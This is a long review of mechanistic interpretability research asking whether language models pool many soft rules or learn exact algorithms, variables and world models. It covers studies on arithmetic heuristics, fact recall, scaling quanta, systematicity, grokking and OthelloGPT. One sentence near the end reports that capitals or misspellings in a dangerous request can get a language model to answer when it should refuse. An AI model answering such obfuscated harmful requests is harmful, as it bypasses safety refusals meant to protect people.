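By this measure, the parts that supposedly matter for each token recover only about an eighth of the training. That is still respectable for this field, as Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10 per cent for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activity of only one layer. But the search for damaging combinations exposed a serious weakness, which is that parts marked as unimportant can matter a great deal in the right combination. After 20 steps of searching, the output differed moderately from the original, and after 320 steps it bore no resemblance to it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of this sensitivity may be accidental interference between parts, and they do not know how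 much resistance to such combinations to demand.

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would produce "her" with everything else switched off, and found that six were enough. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, higher than in the full model. But if the other parts are instead set to the most damaging values the search can find, the probability drops below 0.0005.

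When the researchers required the explanation to survive such a search, it grew from six parts to 150, and the probability of "her" under attack was 0.443. They did not try to explain what all 150 parts do. The six-part explanation is correct, but it omits the parts that keep other words from being predicted instead. An explanation of a language model that seems complete may be short only because nobody tested what it leaves out.

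Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to much larger models, including the eight-billion-weight Qwen-3-8B. They learned sparse features and weight parts together, requiring each part to read or write one feature, which makes the parts easier to interpret. They tested parts of one matrix from the two-billion-weight model Gemma-2-2B by giving a language model four examples that activated a part and one that did not belong. The language model identified the odd one out 62 per cent of the time with their parts, but only 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with parts from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

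The comparison covered only one matrix in each of three models. Cao and colleagues trained the parts to reproduce that matrix's output, which does not show how much of the whole model's behaviour a full set of parts would recover. They also dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because it brought mixed or negative results. Their parts are more readable, but without that requirement they lack the check that revealed how incomplete the six-part explanation was.

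### Does the method impose the parts it reports?

All these methods will return parts whether or not the network has natural divisions. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and how strongly to penalize activity. With a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, so a count of features may reflect the researcher's settings more than the network's knowledge. Even the attention head may be the wrong unit in which to look for rules. Friedman and colleagues looked for rules in each head separately, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing one part of the weights sharply reduced attention to recent words in several heads at once.

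Showing that interventions on the parts have the predicted effects, which is the usual defence, is not enough on its own to rule out that the method invented the parts. A researcher could cut a matrix into arbitrary pieces and still calculate exactly what removing one would do to the matrix's output. A better test is whether the effect is confined to the cases that the proposed rule covers. Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on a part that becomes active at the start of emoticons. They changed the part's output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Conventional retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they admit they picked a favourable case. Still, the success of the edit is hard to explain if the method simply invented the part.

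The researchers also varied the number of parts available to the method by a factor of eight. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, while transcoders used more features whenever they had more. This resolves the concern about dictionary size, but only for one small model. The parts may still be the wrong ones, because every run used the same criteria for a good part, and the researchers say they have no reason to think those criteria are the best.

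Agreement between methods is more persuasive when they start from different units, such as neurons or attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining parallel shortcuts. Nikankin and colleagues had already found something similar by studying individual neurons, without a learned dictionary. Cao and colleagues recovered parts matching a circuit that other researchers had described in 2022 in terms of attention heads, although Cao's team used no information about that circuit in training. Replications of the same method are weaker evidence because they share its assumptions. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe one such effort, in which researchers from five organisations replicated and extended the work on circuit tracing.

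So far the methods agree on the outline of a computation, such as which information travels where, but not on the individual parts. They are also all biased toward explanations in which few parts are active at once. If an answer depended on thousands of tiny contributions, they would all tend to pick out the largest few and treat the rest as error. The increase from six parts to 150 for a single pronoun suggests that this is a practical concern.

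## Do language models work by pooling many approximate rules?

If a network pools rules, several of its parts should each favour the right answer slightly, and together they should favour it strongly. Even an incomplete list of the parts can be enough to check for this pattern. Researchers have found it inside language models that do arithmetic or recall facts. For ordinary text, they have mostly compared a model's predictions with those of simple rules, which tests only the behavioural reading.

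### Rules about nearby words

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules from the last few tokens of a text. For each token, a rule either requires that same token, accepts any token in its place, or leaves it out. The rule then finds every matching passage in the training data and counts what came next:

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{number of matching passages followed by } t}{\text{number of matching passages}}$$

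One story included the words "Roxy loved to". A rule that matches a full stop, any one token and then "loved to" gave "play" as the most probable next word. Nguyen's language model also predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb". There are 378 such rules with up to seven tokens of context.

The model had 160 million weights and was trained on children's stories written by GPT-4. For each of about 22,000 tokens in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's most probable next token matched the model's 79 per cent of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent.

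These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. He notes that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting its word with certainty, would score 100 per cent and explain nothing. He therefore also compared each chosen rule's full list of probabilities with the model's, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For the stories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the longer rules describe the model better.

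A fairer test of prediction uses a single policy fixed in advance. Nguyen tried one that always uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. It agreed with the model on 57 per cent of tokens in the stories and 44 per cent in Wikipedia. More than 20 percentage points of the agreement thus came from choosing the right rule for each case, and Nguyen does not explain how a model might make that choice. He says his rules describe the predictions but do not explain them.

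He also matched each prediction to one rule, whereas Hinton's claim is that many rules combine. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested a fixed combination. They tried to predict the probability that a model gives to a word $w$ from three quantities:

$$\ln P(w) \approx c + \beta_1 \ln P_1(w) + \beta_2 \ln P_5(w) + \beta_3\, S(w)$$

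Here $P_1$ is how common the word is, $P_5$ is how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text, and $S$ is how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. The strengths $\beta_1$ to $\beta_3$ are the same for every word.

The researchers applied this formula to more than 1,400 saved copies of language models from different stages of training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and included two designs that are not transformers. Early in training, word frequency dominated, and the formula explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. Longer word sequences then became more important and the fit declined. But after the first 128 training steps, the formula always explained at least half of the variation, and it did equally well on words not used to fit it.

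This is better evidence for pooling than Nguyen's, because nobody chose a rule separately for each word. It also holds across model designs, though the non-transformer models were all small. However, while $P_5$ is simple to define, calculating it requires counts of word sequences from the whole body of text, which amounts to a huge lookup table.

The fit also declined most in the largest models, around the point in training when they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were using more complex cues by then. If so, the three heuristics are worst at explaining the abilities that make large models useful. Nguyen likewise doubts that rules about individual tokens could explain how a model writes a thirty-line rhyming poem. He speculates that similar rules might apply to categories of words, which would be closer to Hinton's learned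 features.

### One subtraction, many partial answers

Soft rules suit text because most sentences can continue in several ways. Arithmetic is a tougher test of Hinton's claim, since each problem has one right answer and schools teach an exact procedure for finding it. A model that subtracted column by column, borrowing where necessary, would be using hard rules.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such a procedure in four language models: the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". In the smaller Llama model, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model never receives the digits separately.

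To find the parts that mattered, the researchers took problems the model got right and replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. Ordinary hidden units in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of this computation.

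Many of these units responded to a recognizable numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one number, such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation into types like these, which they call heuristics.

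A simplified version of 226 − 68 shows how such units can produce an exact answer. Suppose four units each add 5 points to the scores of the answers they favour. The first is the unit just described, and the other three are invented.

| Answers the unit favours | 158 | 168 | 148 | 156 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 180 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| From 130 to 160 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
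| Ending in 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

A language model makes the probability of each token proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its score. An answer with a score of 20 is therefore about 150 times as probable as one with a score of 15. Among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, the correct answer, 158, gets a probability of 94 per cent, even though each unit raises the scores of at least 31 numbers.

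Removing a unit can have almost no effect or ruin the answer, depending on what the other units cover. Without the "even" unit, 158 still gets 91 per cent, because every number ending in 8 is even. Without the unit for 130 to 160, however, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

The real models behaved similarly. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In a separate test on Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off 25 randomly chosen heuristic units per layer did much less damage.

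This comes close to what the mechanistic reading requires. The researchers stated a rule for each unit, removed the units, and saw the largest effect on the cases the rule covers. But removing the units also affected other cases, and the researchers had defined the types of heuristic themselves after looking at the units.

The models' mistakes also fit the idea of pooled evidence. On the problems that Llama got wrong, the heuristic units together contributed slightly less to the correct answer than on the problems it got right, even though more units applied on average.

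It is less clear that the heuristics are approximate. Subtracting a whole number ending in 8 from one ending in 6 always gives a result ending in 8, provided the result isn't negative. Like the micro-inferences in Hinton's family network, this rule is weak only because many answers satisfy it. The imprecision is mainly in the units, some of which fail to respond to problems that match their pattern. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 also needs a rough estimate of the difference, and the list of heuristics does not explain where that estimate comes from.

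Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it adds 36 and 59, two main paths run in parallel. One produces a rough total, somewhere near 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough path only has to narrow the total down to a range of ten for the two paths together to give 95. The same method would solve 226 − 68 by combining a rough answer near 160 with a final digit of 8.

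Claude uses similar shortcuts, so the heuristics are probably not unique to Llama. But in both studies, the model had to answer without writing out any working. Nikankin and colleagues add that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might solve the problems differently, because the methods taught in schools work on separate digits. Some small networks trained only on arithmetic learn exact algorithms instead of heuristics.

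### Recalling where the Colosseum is

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models combine several mechanisms even to recall a fact such as the location of the Colosseum, which might seem to need a simple lookup rather than soft rules. Most of the mechanisms they found could not give the answer alone.

The researchers used prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly with Pythia-2.8B. In a transformer, the score of each possible next token is approximately a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and layers of hidden units, so they could calculate how much each part added to the score of "Italy", "Rome" or "Spain". They also split each head's contribution according to the earlier words it came from.

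| Mechanism | Words it draws on | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both groups, with some preference for "Italy" |
| Layers of hidden units | Probably the relation | Many countries |

Suppose the subject heads add 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 3 points each to "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then has 6 points and the others have 3 each, which makes it about 20 times as probable as any of them. The subject heads' scores need not depend on which fact the prompt asks for, nor the relation heads' scores on the Colosseum.

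The output of the subject heads can depend very little on the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues also replaced the output of the main relation heads with the output those heads produce for a different subject, and on average the model did no worse. This supports their view that the relation heads contribute a list of possible answers whatever the subject is.

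Pooling of this kind can also produce an exact result. In an example from Chughtai and colleagues, a program decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It starts at −1.5, adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, and adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 and −1.5 for 7. It is positive for multiples of 6 and negative for all other numbers, even though either test alone would misclassify many numbers. The researchers suspect that training favours such sums because several short calculations done in parallel are easier to learn than one long chain.

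The sum explains how the model selects a fact more than how it stores one. Earlier research, which Chughtai and colleagues build on, suggests that early layers of hidden units retrieve many facts about the Colosseum as soon as its name appears, before the model has read the question. The link between the Colosseum and Italy must be among them. Because that link applies to only one building, it is closer to an entry in a table than to a pattern that covers many cases.

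These stored links also seem to work in only one direction. Language models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this is partly because a head that retrieves B from the representation of A cannot retrieve A from B, so training on one direction does little for the other. They consider their evidence for this indirect.

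The study used a small set of handwritten prompts and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens. In a brief check, similar mechanisms appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. But in larger models the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject, so the neat division between the two kinds of head may not hold in models as large as today's.

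### How many skills does a model need?

Researchers have found thousands of heuristics for arithmetic but only four kinds of mechanism for factual recall. Neither finding shows that a whole model holds a vast number of regularities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined this question in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by studying how models improve as they grow.

When researchers increase a language model's size, its average prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Each doubling of size removes roughly the same fraction of the error that is still avoidable. Yet larger models sometimes acquire a particular ability quite suddenly. Michaud and colleagues explain both observations by supposing that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. They make three assumptions:

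1. Each quantum is a skill or piece of knowledge that a model has either learned or not learned.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which text requires each quantum follows a power law.

If $k$ is a quantum's place in the order of usefulness, the share of predictions that need it is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that learning the quantum reduces the error on that prediction from $b$ to $a$. After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average error is $a$ plus $(b-a)$ times the share of predictions that need a later one. Adding up those shares gives approximately

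$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the avoidable error also falls as a power law in the size of the model, with the same exponent $\alpha$.

For the Pythia family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. On these assumptions, that exponent implies a vast number of quanta to learn. The most useful quantum would be needed for about 8 per cent of all predictions, and the thousandth most useful for about one in 22,000. A model that had learned the first million would lack the quantum needed for about 30 per cent of predictions. Halving the avoidable error would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

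However, a quantum can be a single fact or an exact algorithm as well as a rough regularity. One skill identified in a language model, continuing a numerical sequence, follows a rule with no exceptions. The theory therefore supports Hinton's claim that there are a "vast number" of rules more than his claim that they are "approximate".

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits of a string is odd or even. The networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average error fell smoothly. This shows only that the mechanism can work on data designed to suit it.

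The evidence from real text is much weaker. To find quanta in the smallest Pythia model, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways, on the theory that such predictions use the same mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, although most consisted of predictions of the same token. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), quanta found this way often do not correspond to skills people can interpret.

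The sizes of the groups should have fallen off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues consider the two compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but with that much uncertainty, any value from −0.88 to −1.28 would have counted as agreement. The difference also matters more than it seems to, because an exponent of −1.24 implies that doubling the number of quanta removes 15 per cent of the avoidable error, compared with 6 per cent for the exponent measured from model size.

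They also found that predictions of most individual tokens improve at several model sizes, not in one jump. This is consistent with their theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, which would fit the idea of pooling well. But they admit that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and they call the assumption that everything is discrete probably their riskiest. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps.

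A smooth power law in the error also does not by itself point to a power law among skills. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points. Each step of a walk went to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the model had to predict the next point. Nothing in this data follows a power law, yet the error still fell as a power law with more data or a larger model.

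*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses only two measurable properties of language to predict how fast error falls with more data. One is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. The other is how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The predictions have no adjustable numbers and don't require assuming separate skills, and they closely matched the results for models trained on two collections of text.

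More direct evidence for separate steps comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who followed individual tokens through training in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The error on a given token in a given passage typically stayed high for a while, dropped quickly, and then levelled off. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, the drop came at a similar time.

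Many tokens had their drop early, and progressively fewer had it later. Wang and colleagues assumed that every drop had the same shape and could then reproduce how fast the overall error fell from the distribution of these times alone. This worked whether they varied training time, the amount of data or the size of the model. When they used the times to train more on passages with many tokens that the model was about to learn, the error fell 11 per cent faster.

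This study overcomes the main weakness of the earlier test, which relied on one tiny model and 10,000 tokens. But the researchers described each token's history with a single S-shaped curve, which picks out the largest drop and smooths over smaller ones. Improvement on a token also doesn't necessarily correspond to learning a single skill. A model might suddenly get a word right because it has learned one new regularity, or because many slowly strengthening ones have together overtaken a rival answer. Pooling many soft rules could therefore produce sudden improvements even if every rule strengthened gradually.

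Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the assumption that skills are independent. In their version, a network tends to learn a skill early if many examples require it and if the skills it already has make the new one easy to learn. For example, a network that must compute $x^8$ may first learn to square numbers, then apply squaring three times. They trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names, identified candidate skills from the course of its training, and used them to build a more readable model that preserved much of the transformer's behaviour. On this account, a network does more than pool the outputs of separate rules, because later skills use the results of earlier ones as input.

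## Do networks also learn exact procedures, variables and world models?

A program that computes $x^8$ by squaring three times applies the same operation each time to a variable, a placeholder that can hold any value. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, argued that networks of associations have no such structure and that human thought requires it. If they are right, soft rules make up at most part of what a mind knows.

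### The systematicity argument

Their best-known evidence is systematicity. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic theory explains this easily because it treats both sentences as the pattern "x loves y" with its slots filled, and a name that fits one slot also fits the other.

Suppose instead that a network has one unit for each complete thought, and that learning only strengthens the links between units. Such a network could have a unit for the thought that John loves Mary but none for the thought that Mary loves John. More training might add the missing unit, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds are always systematic, and a design that also allows unsystematic minds doesn't explain that.

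Distributed representations don't solve the problem by themselves. If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, the two sentences about John and Mary get the same vector, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Hinton's family network had a related weakness, since it could in effect learn about Victoria twice, once as the person in the question and once as the answer.

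The abstract of *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, they have no adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by building structured symbols out of units and weights, they have only described how the symbolic theory is implemented, not offered an alternative to it. In that case Hinton's soft rules might well exist, but they would matter little to psychology. Connectionists soon produced networks meant to escape the dilemma. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

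### Symbols as an approximation

Paul Smolensky, who devised harmony theory, rejected both options. He argued in 1988 that symbolic rules approximately describe a finer numerical process, much as Newton's laws approximately describe matter that obeys quantum mechanics. His circuit network is an example, since it nearly always obeys the laws of electricity without applying them as explicit rules.

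Smolensky also worked out how a vector could have parts. In a tensor product representation, each element of a structure has a vector $f_i$, and each position in the structure has a vector $r_i$. The whole structure is

$$v = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. In a minimal example, let "cats" be the single number 3 and "dogs" the number 1, and let the subject position be (1, 1) and the object position (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), which is (4, 2). "Dogs chase cats" becomes (4, −2). Adding the two numbers and halving the result gives the subject, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives the object. Neither number stands for a word, yet the pair of them contains the whole structure. The same arithmetic works for a word that has never been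 a subject before.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, (2026) tested whether language models form such vectors without being designed to. They fitted a formula of this type to the internal vectors of seven language models, and studied GPT-OSS-20b in most detail. On tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English, replacing GPT-OSS-20b's vectors with those the formula produced lowered its accuracy by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

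They could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted the part for "clever" as a description of the subject and added the part for "clever" as a description of the object. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across 31 kinds of edit, the edits had the intended effect about 90 per cent of the time.

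McCoy and colleagues take the remaining 10 per cent as support for Smolensky, because a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. On its own this is weak support, since a slightly wrong formula would also cause some edits to fail. Another of their results is stronger support. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the language model's vector for the full stop at its end. It got 71 per cent right with real vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 per cent right with the formula's versions, although it had trained only on real ones. This suggests that the real vectors are noisy versions of the structure the formula describes.

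This doesn't fully meet the 1988 challenge. The researchers had to specify the possible positions in advance, and they used narrow sets of sentences and problems. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data, in which case its behaviour would be unsystematic even though its representations were systematic.

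### An exact algorithm for clock arithmetic

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found an exact procedure inside a much smaller network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized those but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

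From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, which the network does with an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Here $x$ is the angle for $a$ and $y$ is the angle for $b$. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by approximately

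$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a positive strength. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term is at its highest for the correct answer.

The network in the main experiment used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would not have been enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones. With only $k = 14$ and a strength of 1, the correct answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, would score 1, but 45 would score 0.998. This is because 45 is eight more than 37, and eight steps of that size go almost exactly once around the circle. If all five terms count equally, 37 scores 5, 45 scores 1.4, and the best wrong answers, 21 and 53, score 2.6.

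Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas built from sines and cosines, and the accuracy didn't change.

So a network can learn a compact procedure that works for every case and still reach its answers by adding up weak preferences. Each frequency favours the right answer along with some wrong ones, and only their combined contributions single out the right one. The units that do subtraction in Llama work in much the same way, but each covers one range of results or one type of number, while each frequency here applies to every addition problem.

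Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number at first looked less orderly, because researchers who analysed them found all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the way the researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents. When the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent, a few clear frequencies appear and show that the network is doing this addition. Failing to find a simple algorithm therefore doesn't establish that a network uses a mass of soft rules, because the algorithm may be there but hidden by the wrong description.

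Even these tiny networks, each trained on a single task, don't always learn the exact solution. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized only when trained with weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, or some other pressure towards simplicity. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings could lead to different mechanisms for the same sums.

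### Shortcuts first, variables later

Modular addition doesn't need variables in the programmer's sense, so it doesn't test Fodor and Pylyshyn's central argument. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, chose a task that does. They trained a transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each had 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a query for the value of one variable. Finding that value took up to four steps, with irrelevant assignments in between.

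At first the network had learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had learned shortcuts, mainly answering with the number on the first line. That was often correct, since long chains tended to start near the top. Much later it learned to follow the chain, and its accuracy on new programs passed 99.9 per cent.

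To see how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, ran the network on the altered program, and copied its activity at one position into a run on the original. If the answer changed to the new number, that position carried the value. This let them follow the 8 from "b = 8" to "q = b" to "z = q" through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and the third step, so the two steps shared some machinery. In the network's vectors, they also found one group of directions for variable names and another for numbers. Swapping only the names had the predicted effect 87 per cent of the time, and swapping only the numbers 92 per cent.

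When the answer was on the first line, the finished network still mostly used the main shortcut and took it from there. The general mechanism took over only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The same weights thus contained both a rule that is usually right and a procedure that is nearly always right. The chains in the experiment had at most four steps, and the network could not follow a very long chain this way because each step uses some of its twelve layers.

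*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a full-sized language model, Llama3-70B. The researchers gave it two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third, such as "moss tin moss, road plum road, fork snow". The next word should be "fork", because the pattern is ABA. If the examples were "moss tin tin" and "road plum plum", it should be "snow". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between particular words couldn't help. The model got 95 per cent right.

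Yang and colleagues attribute this to three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers compare the words within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Later heads then look up the word that has that role in the unfinished example. For the main test, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the output of the relevant heads from the first prompt to the second pushed the second prompt's answer towards the one the first prompt's pattern required. When the researchers removed the most important heads, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. Removing the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only once almost all of them were gone.

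But the marks for A and B also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model only approximates this procedure, which is closer to what Smolensky proposed than to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary.

### Where does the structure come from?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern and varied the training data. To measure abstraction, they swapped the average activity for role A with that for role B and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer switched 5 per cent of the time when there were two patterns, although the network was already solving the task, and 95 per cent of the time when there were ten. The networks trained on little variety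 first found a statistical solution, and some developed the abstract one after much more training.

When each token always had the same role in training, networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. The architecture mattered far less. Even a network with no attention heads scored 100 per cent on the test of abstraction when its vocabulary was large.

A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can fairly say that this supports their point, since nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity. But it also suggests a different explanation, that minds may be systematic because their experience is so varied that learning cases separately isn't worthwhile. The evidence comes from artificial tasks with sequences a few tokens long, and it doesn't show whether children's experience is varied enough.

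Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn from few examples well enough to weaken the traditional case for symbols in the human mind. For instance, about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. In their view, symbolic systems remain useful for describing the problems minds have to solve, while networks increasingly explain how minds solve them.

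Griffiths and colleagues also describe limits to what neural networks have achieved. Capital letters or misspellings in a dangerous request can lead a language model to answer it when it should refuse. Language models train on trillions of words, while people learn a language from about 10 to 100 million. Networks have also acquired their abilities from language, code and mathematics, which are themselves largely symbolic systems.

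They acknowledge that their argument works only if networks produce these behaviours without implementing symbols. Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that language models sometimes implement something close to symbols. (Taylor Webb co-wrote both papers.) So the old evidence may fail to distinguish the two theories partly because trained networks are more like symbol systems than the connectionists of the 1980s expected.

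### A board inside a model of moves

Beyond using variables to handle information, a network may have a world model, which represents what the information is about. The most closely studied example involves Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Deciding which moves are legal therefore requires knowing each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times.

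In 2022, researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in a board game from lists of earlier moves. The input listed only the squares played, with no information about the board, the colours of the pieces or how pieces are trapped. The network's predictions were still almost always legal.

The researchers then trained probes, small programs trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. A probe with a hidden layer of its own could tell which squares were empty, black or white, but a simple weighted sum could not. Other researchers found in 2023 that the weighted sum failed because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. When they trained a weighted sum to predict whose disc it was, it recovered the board almost perfectly.

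A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. So the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe read one disc as having the other colour. The network then mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports nearly perfect results with simple edits of this kind. The network has a world model, meaning a representation that mirrors the board and affects its predictions.

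In 2024, another group studied how the network works out the state of the board. Their best guess was that it uses a large collection of independent local rules. One hidden unit, for example, responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then adds evidence that B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. This is often true, but discs in that row change colour only if the player already has a disc further along it. The network needs separate units to detect the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The evidence about a square rises and falls from layer to layer as different rules apply. The group could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

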